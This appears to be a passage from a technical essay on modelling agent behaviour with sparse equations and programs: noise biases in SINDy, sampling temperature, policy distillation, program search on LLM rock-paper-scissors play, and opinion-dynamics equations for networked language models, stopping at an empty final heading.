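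Two methods can correct the coefficient in this simple case. The first divides the covariance of ratings two turns apart, 0.0196, by that of ratings one turn apart, 0.028, which gives exactly 0.7. The second averages several ratings of each reply. Averaging four ratings cuts the error variance to 0.0025 and raises the coefficient to 0.66. Both methods require independent errors, and the errors aren't independent if a rater always misreads the same phrase.

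### When randomness helps

Process noise, by contrast, helps identify the coefficient a, because it keeps pushing the agent away from rest. If the researcher measures x exactly, the standard error of a after N turns is about √((1 − a²)/N), or 0.07 for a = 0.7 and 100 turns. The amount of process noise doesn't appear in this formula, because doubling the noise doubles both the scatter in the target and the spread of the states.

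The error is smaller in systems where the effect of past states fades slowly. With a = 0.95, it is 0.03. *Learning Without Mixing* (Simchowitz, Mania and colleagues, 2018) proves a general result of this kind for linear systems, showing that ordinary least squares on a single trajectory is close to the best possible method and that more unstable systems are easier to estimate.

Lasting differences between runs create a bias in the opposite direction from measurement noise. Suppose the resting stances of different runs have a variance of 0.04, equal to the variance within each run. If a researcher pools the runs and fits one constant for all of them, the coefficient becomes

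(0.7 × 0.04 + 0.04) / (0.04 + 0.04) = 0.85.

The agent now appears to need more than four steps to recover halfway from a disturbance, because the regression treats a lasting difference between runs as slow recovery. Fitting a separate constant for each run removes this bias but introduces another, because the constants absorb part of the agent's slow movement. In runs of 20 turns, the coefficient comes out about 0.09 too low on average. Longer runs reduce this second bias, but additional runs of the same length don't.

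### Remedies and what they assume

Smoothing replaces each measurement with a local average or the value of a curve fitted to its neighbors. It assumes that the true signal changes slowly and the noise changes quickly. This is reasonable for a robot arm with a noisy sensor, but not for an agent with process noise, whose sudden changes are real. If the researcher measures x without error and then takes a three-turn moving average, the fitted coefficient rises from 0.7 to 0.90, and the apparent time for a disturbance to shrink by half grows from two turns to nearly seven.

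Other methods estimate the clean trajectory and the equation together. *Simultaneous Identification and Denoising of Dynamical Systems* describes one that penalizes any departure of the cleaned states from the fitted equation. *A Robust SINDy Autoencoder for Noisy Dynamical System Identification* learns the measurement errors during training, but tests this only on the Lorenz system. If the fitted equation has no random term, such methods can remove process noise along with measurement noise.

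The weak form, also called the integral form, avoids differentiating the data. The researcher chooses a smooth test function φ(t) that is zero at both ends of a time window, multiplies the equation by it and integrates over the window. Integration by parts then moves the derivative from the data to φ:

−∫ x φ′ dt = ξ₁ ∫ θ₁(x) φ dt + ξ₂ ∫ θ₂(x) φ dt + …

where the θ's are library terms and the ξ's their coefficients. The formula for φ′ is known exactly, so only sums of the data remain. Take a window of length 1 with measurements every 0.1, each with an error of 0.01, and let φ = t(1 − t). The weighted average slope over the window then has an error of about 0.01, compared with 0.14 for a single forward difference.

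The weak form loses some detail in time, so its windows must be short enough not to blur the dynamics. Some noise also remains in the library terms, so the weak form reduces the shrinkage of coefficients but may not eliminate it. It also needs many measurements during each change in behavior, which a log with one number per conversational turn rarely provides.

*Multi-Fidelity SINDy* compared 10 simulated trajectories containing 1% noise with 100 trajectories containing 25 times as much. The noisy set alone generally gave the least reliable equations, and adding it to the clean set without weighting often did no better. Weighting the data by reliability produced the lowest median errors in most cases. The same approach would suit a study that combines a few careful human ratings with many automatic ones, provided the automatic ratings are noisy but unbiased.

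Ensemble methods refit the equation on many random subsets of the data. A term's inclusion frequency is the share of fits that contain it, and the researcher keeps terms above some cutoff. This exposes terms that depend on a few unusual rows, but not errors common to all subsets. In the shrinkage example, x would appear in almost every fit, with a coefficient near 0.56. Rows from one conversation also depend on each other, so resampling whole conversations is safer than resampling individual rows.

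A Bayesian fit instead gives a range of plausible values for each coefficient. In *Fast and principled equation discovery from chaos to climate*, Zhang, Li and Carvalho (2026) first shorten the library with ordinary regression, then compute these ranges and keep only the terms whose range excludes zero. The ranges can be wrong if the assumptions about noise are wrong. With 10,000 turns of the noisy stance log, a fit that ignored measurement error would give a 95% range of about 0.54 to 0.58, which excludes the true value. Faster methods may make more assumptions. For example, *Rapid Bayesian identification of sparse nonlinear dynamics from scarce and noisy data* (2024) assumes independent Gaussian errors and ignores correlations between library terms and between time points.

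### Recovery as noise rises

The broadest comparison is *MDBench* (Ziaei Bideh, Georgievska and Gryak, 2026), which tested 12 methods on 63 systems of ordinary differential equations and 14 systems that also vary across space. It added measurement noise of about 1%, 3%, 10% and 32% of each value (signal-to-noise ratios of 40, 30, 20 and 10 decibels) and estimated derivatives by finite differences. The main score was the error between the predicted rates of change and the noise-free rates.

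On the 63 ordinary systems, genetic programming methods such as PySR generally had the lowest errors with up to 3% noise. With more noise, they tended to produce long, inaccurate formulas. SINDy's formulas became simpler because thresholding removes uncertain terms, some of which may belong in the true equation. ODEFormer, a neural network pretrained on many example equations, also worked well up to 3% noise but deteriorated quickly from 10% noise.

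Noise increased errors more for systems that vary across space, because their equations contain additional derivatives. The logarithm of the ratio of noisy to clean error averaged 3.13 for these systems and 0.88 for the others, with standard deviations of about 2. If the logarithms are to base 10, noise typically multiplied the error by about 1,300 in the first group and 8 in the second.

These scores measure how well the equations predict, not whether they contain the right terms. Ziaei Bideh and colleagues checked the terms of the ordinary differential equations by hand only for noise-free data. Even then, PySR found all the terms, with coefficients within 5% of the true values, in only 14 of the 63 systems, and SINDy did so in about 10. Noise adds to this problem, and they warn that noisy data can yield an equation with the wrong terms but a low prediction error.

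Zhang and colleagues tested how often fits recovered an equation's structure under noise, using seven chaotic systems with 100 starting points each. A fit succeeded only if it found all the true terms. With 5,000 observations, their Bayesian method succeeded more than 80% of the time on five systems at a signal-to-noise ratio of 27 decibels, or roughly 4% noise. Two systems tolerated about 14% noise. The method outperformed SINDy under noise on six of the seven systems, and on two of those six, SINDy's success rate stayed below 30% at every noise level.

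Removing all noise made the Bayesian method worse on two systems. The method assumes random errors of constant size, but the small errors left in the noise-free data followed a pattern. In one system, the recovered equation included a false constant, and adding a trace of noise restored the method's usual performance. A method can therefore perform poorly even on very clean data if the remaining errors don't match its assumptions.

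### Many runs of a random decision

All of these tests added noise to the measurements of systems that were not themselves random. Lenfesty, Bhattacharyya and Wong-Lin (2024), in *Uncovering dynamical equations of stochastic decision models using data-driven SINDy algorithm*, studied process noise instead. They simulated four models from psychology in which evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold and triggers a choice. In the simplest, the drift-diffusion model, the evidence X starts at 0 and obeys

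dX = A dt + noise,

where A is the drift rate. The trial ends when X reaches 1 (a correct choice) or −1 (an error).

For most models, the researchers generated 10,000 trials at each of 41 levels of difficulty. They fitted SINDy to a single trial, to each trial separately before averaging the coefficients, and to all trials together. The table gives sample estimates for three of the models. Where it shows two numbers, the model has two competing totals, each of which decays and inhibits the other.

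| Coefficient | True value | Single trial | Average of separate fits | All trials together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift-diffusion: drift rate | 0.04 | 0.043 | 0.052 | 0.041 |
| Competing totals: decay | 3 | 1.99, 1.19 | 3.01, 2.92 | 2.89, 2.30 |
| Competing totals: inhibition | 4 | 2.64, 3.15 | 4.10, 4.07 | 3.79, 3.78 |
| Balanced totals: decay | 10 | 1.51, 0.95 | 1.12, 1.11 | 0.87, 0.87 |
| Balanced totals: inhibition | 10 | 1.46, 1.00 | 1.14, 1.18 | 0.90, 0.92 |

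The single trial's estimate of the drift rate was close to the true value by chance. With the noise used here and a typical trial length of 25 time units, the standard error from one trial is about 0.022, more than half the true value. Averaging thousands of trials removes this scatter, but the average was still 30% too high.

The stopping rule can explain the difference. A trial that reaches the threshold of 1 after time T has an average slope of 1/T, so quick trials have high slopes. Two trials lasting 20 and 40 units have slopes of 0.05 and 0.025, which average 0.0375, whereas dividing their total distance by their total time gives 0.033. For this model, theory predicts that the average slope exceeds the drift rate by the noise variance, 0.0121. That gives 0.052, the value in the table. Fitting all trials together avoids this bias because long trials contribute more rows. The same bias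 would affect logs of conversations that end as soon as the agent agrees to something.

Fitting all trials together predicted choices and decision times best overall and took less than half the computing time of separate fits. For the model with competing totals, however, averaging did as well or better. That model is unstable, so small leads grow quickly and noise matters less, which agrees with the result of Simchowitz and colleagues.

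The balanced model was the clearest failure. Its decay and inhibition are equal, so it behaves almost exactly like the drift-diffusion model. When all trials were fitted together, every coefficient came out at about a tenth of its true size. In the fitted equations, the resting sum of the two totals was 0.31, close to the true 0.30, but the sum returned to rest about 11 times too slowly. Smoothing may be partly responsible, because Lenfesty and colleagues smoothed the data before fitting and the true sum returns to rest within about five recorded steps. An equation with only constants, and so no decay or inhibition, predicted the choices best.

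In the fourth model, which contains only odd powers of X and a constant, all three approaches added false X² and X⁴ terms, although the fits predicted choices fairly well. SINDy estimates only the nonrandom part of the equation, so to make these predictions Lenfesty and colleagues supplied the true noise, including the same random numbers as in the original simulation. A study of a real agent would not have this information.

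Many runs from the same starting point help most when the researcher keeps them separate in the regression. Averaging the trajectories first can create dynamics that no run has. In a drift-diffusion model, for example, each decision stops at a threshold, so the average of the stopped trajectories levels off below it, and SINDy may fit a resting point that the model doesn't have. Averaging is safe for linear equations if every run has the same length and follows the same rule, but with nonlinear equations the average may not follow the rule that each run follows.

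### Temperature and token probabilities

Researchers can try to remove a language model's process noise at its source by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks tokens. The software divides the model's raw token scores by the temperature before converting them to probabilities, so a low temperature favors the most likely token. At temperature zero, the model always picks that token.

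Lowering the sampling temperature changes the agent's response rule as well as the noise. Suppose an agent picks the token "cooperate" with probability 0.6 and "defect" with probability 0.4 at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5, it cooperates with probability 0.69, and at zero it always cooperates. Halving the temperature also doubles the effect of every message on the log-odds. At zero, a gradual response becomes all-or-nothing, so a rise in the original probability of cooperating from 0.55 to 0.95 does not change the agent's actions. The agent also visits fewer states at lower temperatures, which makes its equation harder to identify.

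Experiments confirm that the change can be large. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on 500 software problems. With one set of surrounding software, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the problems at temperature 1 but 20.4% at zero. Another model, Devstral-2, scored about the same at 0.2 and at zero, so the effect has to be checked for each agent.

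A model can also get stuck repeating itself at lower temperatures. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave competition math problems to open reasoning models. At temperature zero, one small model repeated the same passage at least 20 times in 30% of its responses, and such loops largely disappeared at higher temperatures. An equation fitted to the looping model would describe behavior that users rarely see at the model's normal temperature.

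Setting the temperature to zero does not guarantee identical runs either. Rounding errors and the way servers group requests can change which token has the highest probability. Bjarnason and colleagues found that pairs of DeepSWE-preview runs typically first differed at token 56 at temperature zero, compared with token 5 at temperature 1. Two runs of another model at temperature zero produced the same 93 tokens of reasoning before diverging, and only one solved the problem.

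Reading the token probabilities reduces measurement noise without changing the agent. If an action corresponds to a single token, one reading gives its probability directly, whereas estimating a probability of 0.7 from 100 sampled actions leaves a standard error of about 0.05. The agent can still act on tokens sampled at its normal temperature, so the process noise that moves it through different states remains. The researcher only has to make sure the probabilities are for that temperature.

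This works less well when the agent can word an action in many ways, because the researcher must add up the probabilities of all the wordings. If the model reasons in writing before it acts, the final token's probability depends on the reasoning it sampled, and may be close to 0 or 1 even when the agent's choice varies widely between runs. The researcher then has to sample the reasoning many times from the same transcript to estimate the overall probability.

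## Equations and programs for agents that choose actions

Many trained controllers have no memory and compute each motor command from the current sensor readings alone. A researcher can also feed the network any readings and record its exact output, which avoids the measurement noise and closed feedback loops that make ordinary logs less reliable. If short equations describe any agents well, they should describe these controllers well.

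### Three equations, one of them about the agent

SINDy-RL, the method of Zolman and colleagues, mainly serves to make training cheaper. The researchers let an agent act at random, fit a sparse equation to how the environment responds, and train a neural network as the policy inside this fitted environment. They then run the network in the full simulation for a while, add the new data, refit the equation and continue training. In their three tasks, this needed 20 to 100 times fewer steps in the full simulation than ordinary training did. If the agent's observations don't contain enough information to calculate the reward, they fit a formula for that too. After training, they fit a formula to the finished network. With x for the state of the environment and a for the agent's action, the three models are:

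| Model | Equation | Would it change if another agent took over? |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | x(k+1) = f(x(k), a(k)) | No |
| Reward | r(k) = R(x(k+1), a(k)) | No |
| Policy | a(k) = π(x(k)) | Yes |

The environment model describes how a cart or a fluid responds to a force, whoever applies it. For a cart carrying a pole at angle θ, the fitted equation for the cart's speed v was

v(k+1) = 0.998v(k) + 0.063a(k) + 0.032cos²θ(k) a(k) + 0.030sin²θ(k) a(k).

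Because cos²θ + sin²θ is always 1, the last three terms add up to (0.093 + 0.002cos²θ)a. The coefficient of a is nearly constant, and the data cannot determine how to divide it among the three terms.

It is easier to mistake the reward formula for a fact about the agent. For a simulated swimmer, it was

r = 0.917v − 0.086θ² + 0.141v²,

where v is the forward speed of the front segment and θ the body's orientation. This looks like a statement of what the swimmer is trying to do. But Zolman and colleagues fitted it to the rewards that the simulator gave out, and an agent that had learned nothing would receive rewards by the same rule. Only the policy formula describes the agent.

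### What the policy formulas kept and lost

To fit the policy, Zolman and colleagues ran the trained network in the fitted environment, added a little noise to the states it visited, and recorded the network's average action at each one. They fitted 20 cubic polynomials to random subsets of these data and averaged their coefficients to get one formula. The table gives the number of terms in a full cubic polynomial without a constant and compares the formula's performance with the network's. Return is the total reward in one run.

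| Task | Readings | Terms in a full cubic | Result of the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swing a pole upright on a cart and balance it | 5 | 55 | Median return about 1% above the network's |
| Swim as far as possible using two joints | 8 | 164 per joint | Median return close to the network's |
| Rotate a cylinder to reduce its drag in a flow | 2 | 9 | Drag reduced by 3.7%, against 8.7% for the network |

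The network for the pole task has 4,674 parameters, so the polynomial is about 85 times smaller. However, the researchers report that the policy formulas "did not end up being sparse", although the fitting procedure favored sparsity. Few people could reason from a polynomial of up to 55 terms. Its coefficients also may not be unique, because the identity sin²θ + cos²θ = 1 makes five independent combinations of the 55 terms equal zero at every angle of the pole.

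Similar returns do not imply similar behavior. In one test, the researchers kept training the pole network until it got worse and became unstable near the upright position. The formula fitted to this network was stable there, and its median return was about 20% higher. Although the formula is a better controller, it is a misleading description of the network because it lacks this instability.

On the cylinder task, the network had learned to switch between full rotation one way and full rotation the other, with only a narrow band of readings producing anything in between. A cubic polynomial cannot switch so suddenly. Suppose an agent outputs 1 when a reading x is positive and −1 when it is negative. The cubic that fits this rule best between −1 and 1 is about 2.81x − 2.19x³, which gives only 0.28 at x = 0.1. The cylinder formula likewise commanded weak rotation over too wide a range of readings.

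The spread among the 20 fitted polynomials gave some warning of where the formula would perform poorly. Most of the data came from states inside the loop that the network follows in the fitted environment. In the full simulation, the formula led the flow into states where the fits disagreed strongly, and had difficulty bringing it back to the loop.

The cylinder formula is the only one of the three that is short enough to read, but it is also the only one that clearly failed. The failure doesn't show that the network's rule is complicated, because the polynomial library has no term for a switch. A program could switch between full rotation one way and full rotation the other way on either side of a curve, using one if-statement and a formula for the curve.

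### A formula that shares the agent's failures

Symbolic regression can produce much shorter policy formulas when researchers already know a good approximation. In *What Does Deep Hedging Actually Learn?*, Zernikov (2026) trained agents to manage the risk of owning a call option, a contract that tends to gain value when the S&P 500 stock index rises. On each of 21 trading days, the agent decides how much of the index to sell short, so that gains on one position offset losses on the other. A standard formula, the Black–Scholes delta, gives this amount as a number between 0 and 1. Zernikov trained a separate network for each test year from 2015 to 2023, using only earlier data and a reward that penalized daily losses without crediting daily gains.

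The networks learned to sell less than the standard amount, by an average of 0.009 to 0.052 depending on the year. Zernikov then used symbolic regression to find a correction g:

amount sold = Black–Scholes delta + g(m, τ, σ),

where m compares the expected future index level with the option's strike price, τ is the time left, and σ is the volatility implied by option prices. The correction for 2016 was σ(e^m − 2.949), which lowers the amount sold by 0.046 when m = 1 and σ = 0.2. The correction for 2017 was just m − 1.045.

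On average, the formulas differed from the networks' actions by 0.021, with a correlation of 0.995. These figures overstate how well the corrections fit, because most of the agreement comes from the Black–Scholes delta, which the search did not have to find. The networks' actions departed from that delta by only about 0.031 on average, although departures in opposite directions partly cancel in this average. In 2017 the formula's error was 0.036, while the network's average departure was 0.009. The formulas also omit the position the network already holds, which is one of its four inputs.

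In trading tests, the formulas kept much of the networks' advantage over Black–Scholes and sometimes increased it. They significantly improved the average result of the worst 5% of episodes in six of the nine years, whereas the networks did so in one. But they failed in the same years as the networks. When the index falls, implied volatility usually rises and supports the option's price, so selling less of the index can pay off. In 2022 the index fell by 19.9% but implied volatility gave the option's price little support, and both the network and the formula earned lower rewards than Black–Scholes, with the formula doing worst. In 2023, both had more variable results than Black–Scholes.

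These shared failures suggest that the formulas captured some of the networks' actual behavior. Still, almost any rule that sold less than the standard amount would have done badly in 2022, so the failures are stronger evidence for the direction of the correction than for its exact form. Zernikov concludes that the formulas miss some of the networks' dependence on local conditions.

Distillation, which copies a network's behavior into a simpler model, can also fail. Bunch, Ergür and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Fast Monomial Orders for Gröbner Basis Computations*, trained agents to speed up a standard method for solving systems of polynomial equations. The agents choose weights that determine how the software ranks the terms of the polynomials. On more than 100 artificial systems, the agents' rankings beat the default about 95% of the time. The researchers then fitted symbolic formulas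 and small decision trees to the agents' choices, but neither worked reliably on new systems.

Bunch and colleagues take this as evidence that the agents exploit structure too complex for simple rules. They may be right, but a failed search for such rules doesn't prove it. The amount of computation jumps when the weights cross certain boundaries, so a formula can predict the weights closely and still put them on the wrong side of a boundary. Each agent also specializes in one fixed set of terms, so the formulas had to predict what training would produce for a new set, which is harder than imitating one network.

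### From recorded choices to a learning rule

A log of discrete choices is harder to use because the quantities that change gradually are hidden. Suppose an agent keeps running estimates, q_A and q_B, of how well two options pay, and chooses A with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−3(q_A − q_B))).

If q_A rises from 0.50 to 0.55 while q_B stays at 0.50, the probability of choosing A rises only from 0.50 to 0.54. The log records only "A" or "B", so a single choice gives almost no information about this change, and SINDy has no column of data for either estimate.

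*Computational discovery of human reinforcement learning dynamics from choice behavior* (2024) describes a way around this problem for human data. Researchers train a recurrent neural network to predict a person's choices, allowing it to carry only a few numbers as memory from one step to the next. SINDy then treats those numbers as the state and finds a sparse equation for how they change. For the agent above, the ideal result after choosing A would be q_A(k+1) = 0.9q_A(k) + 0.1r(k), where r is the reward. Since human choices are noisy, they train several networks to make the result more stable.

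The method recovered several known learning rules in a two-option task. This shows that it can find a short rule when one exists, but not that people follow one. The network might store its memory in a form that makes the equation longer than necessary, as with other learned coordinates.

### Rock-paper-scissors against 15 bots

Wang and colleagues used program search to model the choices of people and language models playing rock-paper-scissors against 15 computer opponents, or bots. A player can win consistently only by finding a pattern in the opponent's moves, and all the bots have one. Seven bots follow a fixed rule 90% of the time, such as playing the move that beats their own last move. The other eight look for patterns in the player's moves and play the move that beats the one they predict. A win earns 3 points, a tie 0 and a loss −1.

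The human data came from an earlier experiment in which 411 people played 300-round games. Wang and colleagues had each of four language models play 20 games of that length against every bot, for 90,000 choices per model. They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.1 and the open model GPT OSS 120B in November and December 2025. The results therefore describe models that are about a year old, and language models have improved quickly at this game. In a 10-round version that other researchers studied in 2024, GPT-3.5 did no better than random play, and GPT-4 did worse than people.

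Both Gemini models and GPT-5.1 won more often than people and approached their best win rates sooner, but late in the games people won about as often as these models. GPT OSS performed worse than people overall, and its win rate fell as the games went on.

Each round was a separate request containing the rules and the full list of earlier moves. The request text was therefore the exact state, and any reasoning from earlier rounds was lost.

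### How well the programs predicted moves

The search began with a program that gives all three moves equal probability. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the changes, and each program could have up to ten fitted parameters. AlphaEvolve scored the programs on simplicity, measured by Halstead effort, and on accuracy. The accuracy score is the typical probability that a program assigned to the move the player made, which is 1/3 for random guessing.

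The search used half of the games. Wang and colleagues refitted each program's parameters to some of the other half and measured its accuracy on the remaining games. This procedure therefore tests the program's structure rather than one particular set of parameter values.

For every player, the best program was significantly more accurate than a model from behavioral game theory, which studies how people actually play games. That model learns how attractive each move is after each of the 81 possible combinations of both players' last two moves, and it also models how the opponent learns. The programs did about as well as a small recurrent network for people and GPT OSS, and better for the other three language models, possibly because the network overfitted.

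These comparisons do not show how much predictable behavior the programs missed, because the best possible score is unknown. Even a perfect model of an agent that plays the three moves with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 would score only 0.45, so the 0.491 scored by the program chosen for Gemini 2.5 Flash is not necessarily low. To find the best possible score, a researcher could send a language model the same history 100 times and measure how often it chooses each move.

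Wang and colleagues also compared the programs' win rates with the real ones. They gave each program the real history up to a given round, sampled its next move, and checked whether that move would have won. The win rates were close, especially against the bots with fixed rules. But because the program received the real history every time, its errors could not accumulate as they would if it played a whole game by itself.

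### The simplest good program

The search produced many programs with nearly the same accuracy. Wang and colleagues chose the simplest program on the Pareto front that scored within 0.005 of the best. They made this choice using the held-out games, which they also used to test the programs. This reuse probably has little effect on the accuracy scores, but such small differences in score could determine which features the chosen program contains.

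Each player's program was then tested on the other players' moves, again after its parameters were refitted. The programs for the two Gemini models and GPT-5.1 were almost interchangeable, with reported differences from the best program of at most 0.017. The program for GPT OSS predicted the other players poorly. Even with refitted parameters, the human program predicted the language models significantly worse than their own programs did, and the language models' programs predicted people significantly worse than the human program did. This counts against using language models as substitutes for people in such experiments.

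### What the programs contain

Each of the five chosen programs has a value table, which records how well the moves have paid, and an opponent model, which records what the opponent tends to play. Their sizes differ:

| Player | Entries in the value table | Entries in the opponent model |
|---|---|---|
| People | 27 | 3 |
| GPT OSS 120B | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 | 9 |
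| GPT-5.1 | 27 | 27 |

An opponent model with three entries records how often the opponent plays rock, paper and scissors. With nine entries, it records how often the opponent plays each move after each possible previous move of their own. With 27, it records how often they play each move after each possible sequence of their last two moves.

Suppose a bot goes from rock to paper, from paper to scissors and from scissors to rock 90% of the time, and makes each of the other two moves 5% of the time. Overall, it plays all three moves equally often. A player who tracks only these overall frequencies expects 0.67 points from any move. After the bot plays rock, a player who uses the nine-entry model expects 2.65 points from scissors, 0.10 from paper and −0.75 from rock.

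The program for Gemini 2.5 Pro combines both parts. After each round, it slightly reduces all its stored values, then shifts the chosen move's value toward the reward it earned and the other two moves' values toward what they would have earned. It then updates the opponent model, predicts the bot's next move and calculates the expected payoff of each response. It adds these payoffs, along with fixed tendencies such as repeating the last move, to the stored values and converts the totals into probabilities. The human program does not learn from moves the player did not make.

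Wang and colleagues conclude that the stronger language models win more often because they maintain more complex models of their opponents. The sizes in the table fit this explanation, but they come from only five programs. A player could also exploit the bot in the example without predicting its moves, by using a 27-entry value table that stores a value for each move after every combination of the players' previous moves. Such a table can record a high value for scissors after the bot plays rock.

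Comparing the sizes of the opponent models can also mislead. The human program gives recent moves more weight in its three frequencies, and uses those frequencies to weight entries in the value table. If the weight on recent moves is high enough, the frequencies record only the opponent's last move, so even this small model can respond to sequences. The human program also describes an average player, because most people played only one game and the researchers fitted one set of parameters to all of them. If some people track sequences and others don't, the best single program may have a smaller opponent model than many individuals would need. A more direct test of the explanation would be to shrink the opponent model in the Gemini programs and measure how much accuracy and simulated win rates fall.

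The researchers call the programs "mechanistic hypotheses validated by predictive fit to data", not established mechanisms. The language models' mechanism must differ in at least one way, because the programs carry their tables from round to round, while the language models had to work everything out again from the list of moves. Wang and colleagues suggest checking whether anything in the models' internal activations corresponds to the value table or the opponent model.

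The programs may also reflect the tendencies of Gemini 2.5 Flash, the language model that wrote them. The prompt described it as an expert in behavioral game theory and asked for models of human behavior. Wang and colleagues checked the Pareto fronts for people and Gemini 2.5 Pro and found that nearly all the programs updated values from rewards, and that most of those that fit well included an opponent model. The chosen programs were therefore not outliers. But both features are standard in the field, so a language model with this prompt would be likely to try them whether or not the players used them.

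### Is a 27-entry table compact?

The programs are compact in that they have at most ten parameters to estimate, while the recurrent networks have hundreds or thousands. Researchers do not fit the 27 entries of the value table, because the entries all start at the same value and the program changes them during the game.

The programs are shorter than the recurrent networks, but they carry more numbers from one round to the next. The GPT OSS program carries 10, the human program 33, each Gemini program 38 and the GPT-5.1 program 57, while the networks carry between 8 and 32. Even 57 numbers are far fewer than the nearly 600 moves in the history that GPT-5.1 received before the last round.

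A reader with some programming experience can see from the code what kind of learner it describes, but has to run the program on the first 149 rounds to predict the move in round 150. The stance equation was easier to reason from because its resting point and speed of recovery could be calculated with a line of arithmetic.

The simplicity score barely penalizes large tables, because a table with 27 entries takes barely more code than one with nine. The smaller table therefore had little advantage in the search if both predicted about equally well, so the difference in size between the opponent models of GPT-5.1 and the Gemini models may not mean much.

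The value table may also be larger than the game requires. Rock, paper and scissors play equivalent roles in the rules, so a player who treats them alike needs only nine values instead of 27. An experiment could test whether a language model does this. The model would see a bot follow rock with paper and paper with scissors, but would not see what it plays after scissors. The programs store these cases separately, so the first two would not change their values for the third. A player who has understood that the bot always plays the move that beats its last one will expect rock and play paper. If the language model plays paper the first time, the program fitted to it has the wrong structure, even if that program predicts ordinary games well.

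### Programs from a short log

Wang and colleagues searched for each language model's program using 150 games, or about 45,000 choices, whereas Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, wanted to predict an agent from only a short stretch of its behavior. In their method, ROTE, a language model reads a record of what the agent observed and did, and writes many short Python programs that could explain it. Each program predicts one action at every step. To allow for mistakes and randomness, ROTE gives that action probability 1 − ε and divides ε equally among the others. It then weights each program by how well it explains the record and how plausible it was beforehand, and combines the predictions of the best ones.

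The weights can shift quickly. Suppose there are five possible actions and ε = 0.1, so the predicted action has probability 0.9 and each other action has probability 0.025. If one program correctly predicts nine of ten actions and another predicts seven, the ten actions are (0.9/0.025)², or about 1,300, times as likely under the first program. This factor is reasonable if the agent's deviations are independent, but it greatly overstates the evidence if one misunderstanding caused all the errors.

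Jha and colleagues tested ROTE in a simple grid world, where ten hand-written programs controlled the agents, and in a household simulator, where a language model controlled a robot. ROTE also predicted the actions of people playing in the grid world about as well as other people did. It did up to 50% better than the alternatives, which included a neural network trained to imitate the agent and a language model that predicted the next action directly. In the household simulator, ROTE predicted only the type of action the robot would choose near the end of a task, such as picking something up.

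A program inferred from such a short record may describe the agent's current task instead of its general rule for responding. In one example, a robot picks up a toy and puts it on a chair, and ROTE favors programs that bring toys to chairs. Such a program can predict the next few actions well, but it contains no information about what the robot would do if someone asked it to stop.

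## Equations for conversations and groups of language models

Conversations consist of text, so researchers have to turn each message into a number before they can fit an equation. They usually use a stance score, which measures how strongly a message supports or opposes some statement.

### From messages to scores

In *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026) scored posts using a neural network that turns texts into vectors and is sensitive to stance. A post's score is its similarity to a text that asserts a statement minus its similarity to a text that denies it.

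*Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues, 2026) used a second language model to rate each message from −3 to 3. *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a classifier, trained on tweets, that rates how positive a text sounds. This classifier suits the paper's topic, the character of an invented person called Noah, but it would mislead in a political debate, where an angry message can support the proposal.

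Researchers can also use a model's output probabilities instead of its generated text. In *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, Dhayalkar (2026) asked models for a two-digit percentage and averaged all 100 possible answers, weighting each by the probability the model gave it.

Even a small scoring error can matter if it always goes in the same direction. Akbar, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents*, stored each agent's belief as a number outside the language model, so they knew its true value. One language model turned the belief into a comment, and another read the comment back into a number. A fixed formula then updated the listeners' beliefs. The correlation between the speakers' stored beliefs and the numbers read from their comments was 0.94 to 0.97.

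In one test, 20 easily persuaded agents discussed an invented policy, starting from an average belief of 0.50. Averaging should have kept them near that value. The average ended at 0.50 with GPT-5.4 and 0.44 with GPT-5.4 mini, but at 0.15 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.01 with Llama 4 Scout. The formula gave the agents no preferred opinion, so errors in writing and reading the comments must have moved the group.

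### Building the equation term by term

Let z_i(t) be agent i's score at step t, from −1 (opposed) to 1 (in favor), and let n_i(t) be the average score of the neighbors whose messages it reads. The simplest equation, which the statistician Morris DeGroot proposed for people in 1974, averages the two:

z_i(t+1) = λ_self z_i(t) + λ_neigh n_i(t).

The weights are never negative and add up to 1. Suppose two agents start at 1 and −0.6, and each gives a weight of 0.7 to its own value and 0.3 to the other's. After one step they are at 0.52 and −0.12, and over time they converge to 0.2, the average of their starting values.

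The Friedkin–Johnsen model adds a term, λ₀z_i(0), that pulls each agent toward its first opinion. If the weights are now 0.5 on the agent's own score, 0.3 on its neighbor's and 0.2 on its first opinion, the two agents settle at different scores, 0.4 and 0.

Another possible term is λ_b b, a pull toward a fixed opinion b that belongs to the language model itself. If this term replaces the attachment to the first opinion, with λ_b = 0.2 and b = 0.6, both agents end at 0.6. The gap between them shrinks by 80% per step, but their average moves only 20% of the remaining distance to 0.6 in each step, so the agents agree with each other long before they reach 0.6.

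The three equations differ most clearly when the same agents start somewhere else:

| Equation | End point from 1 and −0.6 | End point from −0.2 and −1 |
|---|---|---|
| DeGroot | Both at 0.2 | Both at −0.6 |
| With attachment to the first opinion | 0.4 and 0 | −0.5 and −0.7 |
| With a fixed opinion of 0.6 | Both at 0.6 | Both at 0.6 |

A plain average of old scores would give the same forecast for both groups, and a trend line fitted to the first group would provide no information about the second.

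The last candidate gives more weight to similar opinions. It multiplies the weight of each neighbor j by e^(−γ|z_i − z_j|), then rescales the weights to keep their total the same. With γ = 2, a neighbor whose opinion is 0.2 away counts about 13 times as much as one 1.5 away. This candidate predicts that camps with very different opinions can persist for a long time, even if agents within each camp quickly agree.

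Comparing these equations serves the same purpose as sparse regression, but the search is far smaller because the researchers choose a handful of combinations by hand. The fixed opinion is a constant term. In the stance example, deleting a term of this kind gave the agent the wrong resting point.

### Thirty agents in a debate

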